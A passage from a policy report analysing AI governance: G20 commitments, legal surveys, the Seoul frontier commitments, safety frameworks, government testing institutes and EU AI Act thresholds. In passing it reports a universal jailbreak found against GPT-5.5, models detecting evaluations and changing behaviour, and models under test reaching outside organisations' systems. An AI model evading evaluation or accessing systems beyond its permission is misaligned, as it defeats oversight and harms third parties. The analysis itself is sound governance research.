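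This produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 22 per cent of the provisions, or about 84, are in binding law. More than half of these come from the EU and Brazil, and one comes from India. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding instrument of their own that applies to general-purpose AI. This half includes France and Germany, which rely on EU law, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile and Nigeria, where the strongest texts are guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed.

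South Africa had nothing that met the team's criteria in any of the four areas, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Yet the country chaired the G20 in 2025 and scored +1 on the New Delhi commitment. Both results can be correct, since a government can take an active part in talks about international AI governance without having any rules on general-purpose AI at home.

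The figures on evaluation are the most relevant to a testing protocol. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six of them in binding law. Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of the four apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. In the paper's abstract, however, they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, which would leave only the EU provision.

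Many of the non-binding provisions would be hard to apply even if a parliament made them law. Of the 136, 90 allow or expect self-assessment and 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). Most name a kind of test, such as safety testing or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but don't specify the benchmark or the result that would count as a failure. Only two provisions in the whole sample call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do and would be needed to assess whether it could help someone make biological weapons. One is in a voluntary EU code and the other is in a British institute's account of its own methods.

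Of the twenty binding instruments in the sample, only five define general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. A rule for general-purpose AI is clearer if it defines the term, so on the scales from *The Concept of Legalization*, the instruments with higher obligation tend to have lower precision in this respect. One plausible reason is that definitions are easier to include in a strategy paper, because nobody can be fined for falling within them. Another is that many of the binding laws were written for elections, courts or online safety and cover AI only incidentally.

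Delegation is also weak. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but according to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

The prohibitions also fit poorly with testing before release. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Testers can look for a capability before release, but a forbidden use is discovered only after someone has misused the model. None of the prohibitions sets a capability threshold that would trigger it.

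For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues checked whether each duty had four elements: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU provisions, one in the AI Act and one added by a 2026 amendment. The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty missing any of the four elements cannot be enforced in practice. That standard may be too strict. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report "without undue delay" and sets no fixed deadline, but it can fine them, and a regulator could surely make a case against a developer that failed to report an incident for a year.

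The share of provisions in binding law also understates the pressure that some guidance exerts. Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI in this dataset, but an expert told the team in an interview that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as an order to obey. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice on AI can expect the supervisor to raise it at the next inspection. In Chile, commercial chatbots now identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry had at first resisted. These examples come from interviews and informed inference, so it is hard to know how typical they are. They suggest that a non-binding text works best when it comes from an authority that already has power over the company, and the G20 has no such power.

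Schwab and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their count. They recorded what the texts require but did not observe whether anyone complies. They picked the sample by hand and excluded defence and national security. The four areas and their thresholds draw partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Because the team generally made one record per section, a long document with weak requirements can contribute more provisions than a short, strict one.

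### A score for 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers far more countries and subjects. It scores 135 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on how responsibly their governments govern AI. Researchers in each country collected public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, a period that began less than two months after the New Delhi summit. They assessed 376 policy frameworks (such as laws, strategies and guidelines) and 828 government initiatives.

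The index has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each, government policy counts for 60 per cent of the score, the work of civil society organisations for 10 per cent, and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 per cent. Countries lose points if there is credible evidence that their governments have used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as social scoring.

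Adams and colleagues found some form of commitment to responsible AI in 128 of the 135 countries, but the average score was only about 35. They counted each framework's coverage of a topic as a separate case. Among cases where a framework was active, they found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent overall and 45 per cent in the Global South. In the Global South, 78 per cent of cases were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

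These numbers give a fair idea of how far governments fall short of their own policies, but the researchers defined "implementation" loosely. They counted a case as implemented if they found one government initiative that put the framework into practice. The most common initiatives were training courses and workshops, which they found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. A workshop can therefore count towards the 55 per cent, as it can towards the G20 Research Group's +1. On the other hand, the researchers relied on public evidence, so they will have missed work that governments did without announcing it.

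The index also recorded 76 cases since its first edition in which a country gained enforceable coverage of a topic. Adams and colleagues attribute 51 of them, about two-thirds, to a single regulation, the EU AI Act, which they counted separately for each of 21 EU countries and for each topic it covered. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* that the method changed too much between the two editions for overall scores to show progress.

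Frontier testing has little effect on the final score. The closest indicator is "Safety and Security", one of four policy indicators under trust and safety. By the published weights, it counts for 0.60 × ¼ × ⅕, or 3 per cent, of a country's total before any penalty. A country's share of low-carbon energy, one of two background conditions under ethics and sustainability, also counts for 3 per cent (0.30 × ½ × ⅕). This weighting is defensible in a general index of responsible AI, which has to cover workers, children and the environment. But a government could make pre-release testing mandatory with little change in its ranking. The index does not assess AI companies or individual systems.

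### Rating the institutions

A law may still do little if the institutions behind it are weak. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) addresses this problem by rating six governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six requirements drawn from political theory. Legitimacy means that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept the reasons for it. Accountability means that someone can observe the conduct of those in charge, make them justify it and impose consequences. Corrigibility means that an outside authority can correct or stop the system. Non-domination means that people affected by a decision can contest it. Subsidiarity means taking decisions at the lowest level that works, and resilience means holding up under stress.

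| Arrangement | Strained | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US state courts | 3 | 0 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | 3 | 0 |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | 2 | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 3 | 1 |
| Voluntary commitments by frontier developers | 2 | 4 |

The British institute failed on corrigibility because it cannot compel a developer to change or withhold a model. Rost rated the voluntary commitments strained on corrigibility and subsidiarity, and failed them on every other criterion. He acknowledges that another rater might have failed them on corrigibility too, since only the companies can correct anything.

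Rost rated the institute's accountability as adequate and that of the EU AI Act as only strained, although the Act is binding law backed by fines. The institute publishes its evaluations and answers questions in Parliament. The Act leaves many developers to assess themselves, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities they needed. The ranking is open to dispute, but it is a useful reminder that counting binding provisions can overstate progress, because a law can impose strict duties without the authorities needed to enforce them being in place.

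Rost also raises a problem that counting laws cannot measure, which is whether the tests themselves are reliable. He cites evidence that frontier models can often detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even a country with a perfect score on mandatory testing might therefore be relying on tests that miss dangerous capabilities.

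His ratings deserve some caution because he made all of them himself, using a framework he developed. He also points out that the arrangements with the most capable AI have the weakest institutions, so six cases aren't enough to tell whether AI capability or weak institutions explain the poor ratings. He offers his patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

### Did the declaration cause anything?

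None of these measures can establish that the G20's New Delhi declaration caused a government to take useful action on AI after September 2023. That would require knowing what the government would have done without the declaration.

The timing of some measures is evidence that the declaration did not cause them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the most important binding law in all these counts, in April 2021, more than two years before the New Delhi summit, so the Act cannot have begun there. Argentina's seminar on web accessibility took place only eleven days after the leaders adopted their text and was the third in a series, so the declaration is unlikely to have inspired it. Raina and Batra still had good reason to list the seminar, because their rule required them to establish what each member had done, not why.

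The G20's decision-making adds to the problem. Because any member can hold up a text, leaders tend to promise things that every government already does or is content to do. One would therefore expect high compliance even if declarations had no influence, and the easier a promise is to keep, the less compliance reveals about the declaration's effect. Governments were also hearing much the same message from the OECD, the United Nations and the AI summits, so a single action, such as Argentina's agreement to the UN resolution, could be a response to any of them or to none.

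The sample that Schwab and colleagues chose allows a rough comparison of eleven G20 members with nine other governments. If South Korea counts, four of the eleven members are under a law that obliges developers to evaluate their models, and none of the nine outsiders is. But three of those four (the EU, France and Germany) are covered by the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the declaration. Three outsiders (Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) have drafted binding evaluation duties in bills that have not passed, compared with only one member, Brazil. Kenya and Nigeria are not clearly outsiders, however, because they belong to the African Union, which has a G20 seat. The sample is far too small to settle whether belonging to the G20 leads a government to regulate AI testing, but it contains no obvious sign that it does.

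Declarations may even delay binding rules. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, suggests in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. He presents this as a danger, not a finding. Like the optimistic view, it is hard to test because nobody can observe how much pressure there would have been without the declarations.

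A low compliance score would not prove that a declaration had failed, either. If declarations work by changing what officials regard as normal, the effect could take a decade and pass through several other texts. A principle that leaders endorsed in 2019 might shape a law in 2029 without affecting a compliance score. The G20 Research Group assessed compliance with the New Delhi declaration over only thirteen months.

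Better evidence would have to come from internal government records of who cited which text when a ministry drafted a bill or dropped its objections to one. The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI treaty provided this kind of evidence when they acknowledged what they had taken from the OECD and from the Bletchley declaration. If the drafters of a national testing law did the same for the G20 New Delhi Declaration, researchers could debate how much the declaration had contributed, which they cannot do with the scores.

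## Voluntary testing commitments that followed the AI summits

Rules on AI testing are hard to trace to any G20 declaration, but the effects of the international AI summits are easier to trace. Governments signed a declaration on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Sixteen companies promised in writing in Seoul six months later to assess their most capable models and to hold back any that were too dangerous. Many of them then published policies explaining how they would do this, and government institutes tested some of their models before release. Because the companies took part voluntarily, their record is good evidence of what a declaration can achieve without a law.

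### From Bletchley to Seoul

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, backed the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and mentioned safety testing as one way to meet it. They did not specify who should run the tests or what should happen after a bad result.

At the same summit, a smaller group of countries and companies went further than the declaration and agreed to state-led testing of next-generation models before deployment, including through new government institutes (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *For People, Planet, and Progress*). The British chair set out the agreement in a separate statement, which ten countries, the EU and several leading developers supported. China had signed the declaration but did not join this statement.

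In Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies each made promises about dangerous AI capabilities. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The risks they had in mind included biological and chemical weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contains no such threshold. The companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, and without a shared one, each company could decide for itself what level of risk was unacceptable.

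Governments then wrote less about AI safety in their summit texts. Singh and colleagues count fifteen references to it in the Bletchley Declaration, fourteen in the Seoul one, six in the Paris statement and none in the AI Impact Summit declaration of 2026. The company promises from Seoul have outlasted this decline and are still the most detailed testing commitments from any of the summits.

### Six questions for the Seoul commitments

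The companies' text is called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The table applies the six questions for a testing protocol to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

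| Question | Answer in the Seoul text |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The signatories, by a voluntary promise |
| Which models trigger it? | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| What do the testers test for? | "Severe risks", which each company specifies |
| Who checks? | The company, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Which result bars release? | A risk above the company's own threshold that safeguards cannot bring down |
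| What follows a breach? | No penalty |

On the fifth question, the signatories promised more than the G20 ever has. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This covers development as well as release, so a company that kept to it would stop work on such a model even if it had no plans to release it. They also agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out thresholds too vague to check.

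The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. Signatories should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and explain how they chose the number or description. But a company could set a threshold that none of its models would ever reach and still formally meet the commitment.

The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap. A model counts only if it can do a wide variety of tasks and its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this excludes a model slightly behind the leaders, even if it can do everything that made last year's leading model dangerous. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which was not a signatory, described its April 2026 V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A signatory with a similar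 model could argue that its commitments did not cover that model.

The commitments give outsiders only a small role in checking companies. Companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others help assess their risks, so a company that involves nobody can comply by saying so. They must be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Signatories may also change their approach over time, as long as they publish an update with their reasons.

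On the three scales of legalization, the Seoul text is at the bottom for obligation and near the bottom for delegation, but it is much more precise than the G20 declarations. It leaves most of the detail to the frontier safety framework that each company committed to write by the Paris summit.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because it covers each step from testing to release. This description follows the April 2025 version. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned changes, so later versions may differ in some details.

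OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. This version covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could open new routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

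OpenAI runs automated tests as it develops a model and treats certain scores as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. To examine the model more closely, it can bring in experts to attack the model or measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends whether to treat the model as High or Critical.

Before releasing a model that has reached High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs them during development too. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, banning accounts and limiting full capabilities to vetted users. The advisory group reviews the evidence that these measures work, OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model, and a board committee oversees the process.

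OpenAI can therefore still release a model with a High result if the company itself judges that the safeguards are good enough. It may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it has to announce the change publicly and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much depends on the judgment about safeguards. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI decided to offer the public a version with safeguards against dangerous requests. The institute's experts had tested those safeguards and, after six hours, found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round them. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that, in its own tests, the final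 version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. The institute could not properly test that version.

OpenAI may well have been right about its safeguards, and Transformer does not claim that the model was dangerous, but the public had only the company's word for it. The framework had worked as written, since outsiders found a fault and OpenAI responded before release. However, no one outside the company had the power to delay the release until somebody had checked the repair.

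There is also evidence that these procedures change what companies do. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Acting without proof of danger was sensible, since tests can miss a capability.

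### Government institutes that test by agreement

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. Both institutes were later renamed as the politics changed. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Singh and colleagues say the institutes' work has shifted from earlier concerns such as bias towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

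An institute needs the developer's permission to test a model. The two agree on what the evaluators can see and for how long, and the tests are often on an unreleased version. The evaluators tell the developer what they found and publish some of the results. If the developer gives them too little time or an unfinished version, as may happen when a launch date is close, they can complain or publish a cautious report, but they generally can't demand more access or delay the launch.

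Much of the institutes' useful work is building tests. CAISSI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average; the best reached about 67 per cent. FedScoop also reports that when models identified a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases. Scale and the government keep the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the underlying skill. DualChem helps with the third question, about what to test for, but leaves the fifth open because nobody has said which score should keep a model off the market.

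The institutes cannot block a release, but their governments still have some power to do so. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, according to press reports summarised by Hashim (2026) in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Two White House offices made the decision, not the testing institute. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and complains that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The episode suggests that a government can stop a release by pressuring the company when it is worried enough. But developers cannot plan for an unwritten rule, and another administration could drop the practice without repealing anything.

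### What the institutes do together

The institutes have worked together since November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of their International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST, the US standards agency, announced findings from a first joint test at the time. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

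The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of these are G20 members in their own right. China and India do not belong to the network, so it can't represent the G20, and any agreement within it leaves out China, which has the strongest developers after the United States.

One of its early exercises tested whether AI models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. The participants describe the design and results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They tested two open-weight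 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts that invited the models to do something harmful. The prompts fell into five groups: privacy, non-violent crime, violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The testers then had the answers rated by another AI model, which is fast and cheap, and by a person who knew the language.

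The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so a team relying on it alone could have mistaken a marking error for a fault in the model. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, more thorough checks on the AI judge, and clearer instructions for human raters. If a testing law required tests only in English, a model could pass and still give dangerous help to people writing in another language.

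A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The United States belongs to the network and is home to most of the developers, but it is not on the published lists of participants for the language and agent exercises.

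In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, meant mainly for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the members' advice on choosing a benchmark that fits the evaluator's purpose, keeping results comparable between tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, and logging what happened so that others can check it. The third point matters because a tester who gives a model poor instructions or too few tools may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

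Members also published views on open questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their methods while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or prepare a model for the test. France's institute recommended that evaluators with little time first ask which decision their results will inform and what result would change that decision. This is often unclear in voluntary testing, because the developer makes the decision and doesn't have to commit to it beforehand.

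### The Hiroshima code and the New Delhi commitments

In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, separately backed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The first of its eleven actions is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, and to combine internal testing with independent external testing. Developers choose the tests themselves, and no result would bar a release.

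A regular reporting system sets the Hiroshima code apart. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire asking developers how they carry out the code, and it publishes their answers. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, information security and incident management. Twenty organisations had answered when the OECD reviewed the first round in *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). The OECD does not score the answers or test the models they describe. Readers can compare companies' claims, which is more than most voluntary schemes offer, but a company that reports having no outside testing risks only embarrassment.

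Companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, alongside the governments' declaration. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

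There are two commitments, and both ask companies to measure something. The first asks them to study AI use in order to inform policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). They are to do this by publishing statistics drawn from anonymised and aggregated usage data (Kumar, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, 2026). According to The Asia Group, the deadline is the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027.

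Under the second commitment, which concerns evaluation, companies will work to ensure the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", and help build "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for languages that developers have neglected. A benchmark in Telugu could test whether a model gives good farming advice in that language, but it could equally test whether the model's safeguards fail. The institutes' joint exercise suggests that safeguard failures are worth checking for, but the companies have not promised to do so.

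Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the second commitment as a large step but explain why it may have little effect. Some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and many tests are translations that miss local needs. For example, a health test translated from English may have little on tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most of the West. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues also want independent evaluators, because programmes that give researchers access to models often let the company pick the researchers.

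Fortune called the two New Delhi pledges "safety commitments", which stretches the term, because neither deals with the severe dangers that the Seoul signatories had promised to assess. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to the magazine that national security and loss of control had come up constantly in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad that there were any commitments and hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements. Compared with Seoul, though, the companies moved away from that goal by making easier promises on different subjects without strengthening the harder ones.

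### How far companies have kept their promises

The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether each signatory published a framework. Sixteen companies signed originally, and four more had joined by early 2025. About ten months after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy, or 60 per cent of the signatories, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The twelve included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but not Mistral AI, Samsung or Zhipu.ai.

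Publishing a framework is a low bar, and those twelve were poor by the standards of older dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical fields. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk or specified the capability at which the company would pause development.

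Low scores don't prove that the companies broke their commitments. The Seoul signatories never promised to meet nuclear or aviation industry standards, and they expressly allowed thresholds based on capabilities instead of numerical estimates of risk. The missing pause points matter more, because without a pause point it's hard to show that a company should have stopped and didn't.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether companies had kept an earlier set of promises, made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and rated sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored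 zero.

That last figure may understate how secure the companies are, because the method relies on public disclosure and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. A firm with excellent security that it never describes will score zero, and outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promise. Wang and colleagues treat this as a problem with the commitments themselves, and recommend that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

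The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) graded seven leading developers. Only three, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its grades warrant some caution, but it is fairly easy to check whether a company has published such tests.

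Loose wording can make a breach hard to prove, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google released an experimental version of the model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. The companies that made the commitments had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Both sides had an argument because the promise set no deadline, and adding a phrase such as "before release" would have settled the dispute.

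These studies mostly cover 2024 and 2025, before the most serious changes to the frameworks. There is now at least a plan for continuous monitoring. After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track what participants agreed at each summit and how far they have carried it out.

### Anthropic's pledge and the White House Accord

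Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

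The earlier pledge was valuable mainly because it would hold even when it put the developer at a disadvantage. The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that if the most cautious developer stops and the others carry on, the same dangerous capabilities will arrive slightly later, from companies that care less about safety. But this argument applies to nearly every voluntary limit, and a limit would be most useful in a race where nobody has a significant lead.

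It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. It had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and a policy of continuing because rivals are close seems to contradict that. But signatories may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did publish the new policy. No court or agency is responsible for deciding which reading is right. A legal duty would have been different, because a company cannot repeal a law when the market becomes more competitive.

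Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but in practice nobody can enforce it in court.

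An external auditor would be better than companies assessing themselves, if it gets proper access and can publish its findings. However, auditing a company's controls is different from testing a model. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own release procedure without knowing whether the model is dangerous, just as a financial auditor can approve the accounts of a firm with a bad product. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses a similar problem with leading companies' recent promises to let outside evaluators into their operations, and how to make sure the results are useful.

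### Does voluntary testing prepare the way for a law?

Supporters of voluntary testing have a good answer to much of this criticism. A legislature can't require a test that nobody knows how to run. Evaluators had to learn by trying methods on real models, and developers were probably more willing to let them when a bad result wouldn't bring a fine. On this view, the lack of penalties is a drawback worth accepting for the first few years, and the law can come once the methods are sound.

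The record supports much of this. The joint language exercise found faults in the testing method that would have been embarrassing in a statute, and the network's guidance gives regulators a starting point. The frameworks have already influenced law, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI draws on the same sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards. The GPT-5.6 episode also lends support. According to Hashim, Axios reported that the White House held the model back partly to give the government time to finish its testing framework. With a finished framework, officials might have had a standard to apply instead of improvising.

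But the argument justifies voluntary testing only as a temporary stage, and it leaves open when that stage should end. Because the models keep changing, developers can always say that the science is immature. More than two years after Seoul, evaluators have better benchmarks and shared advice on running them, but governments still have not agreed on the risk thresholds that their ministers promised to work on. Better measurement helps with choosing a threshold, but the choice also requires deciding how much danger to accept for the sake of a useful product.

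A law that left the tests to a technical body could also have produced the same methods, even if it gave no power to block releases at first. Evaluators would have learned as much, and probably more, because companies would have had to give them full access. Rost calls the companies' voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems. If so, the commitments are serving in place of a law for now, and it is fair to judge them on how well they do that as well as on what future regulators learn from them.

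The delay looks riskier after 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which models under test reached the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents undermine the assumption behind the usual argument for testing before release, which is that a model can do little harm until the public gets it. They also expose a gap in the voluntary scheme. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and the four main subjects in AISI's summary of the network's guidance concern whether test results are valid, not whether the tests are safe to run.

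Supporters could reply that these cases came to light because companies were testing, and that without the tests the same behaviour might have first appeared among customers. That is a strong argument for more testing but a weaker one for letting developers set the conditions, since the organisations whose systems the models reached had never agreed to take part. A developer can't consent to a risk on their behalf, and protecting people who had no say in a decision is a common reason for laws.

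## National and regional laws that bind frontier developers

By December 2026, the EU, California and South Korea had laws in force that place duties on the companies building the most capable models, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. China covers many of the same products through rules on public AI services. Japan has an AI law without penalties, and India has no AI statute.

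These laws contain four kinds of duty for developers: to publish information, such as how they assess risk; to report to a government body; to let an outsider audit them; and to withhold a model from release until some condition is met. The duty to withhold matters most for a testing protocol, because a company could fulfil the first three and still release a dangerous model.

### The EU AI Act and its threshold

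The AI Act has a special class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. Under the criteria in *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the class, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

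Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it can determine which models the rules cover because a developer can estimate it from its training plan before the model exists. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when advances in technology make it outdated, and can do so without a new law.

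Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice should often arrive before the model is finished.

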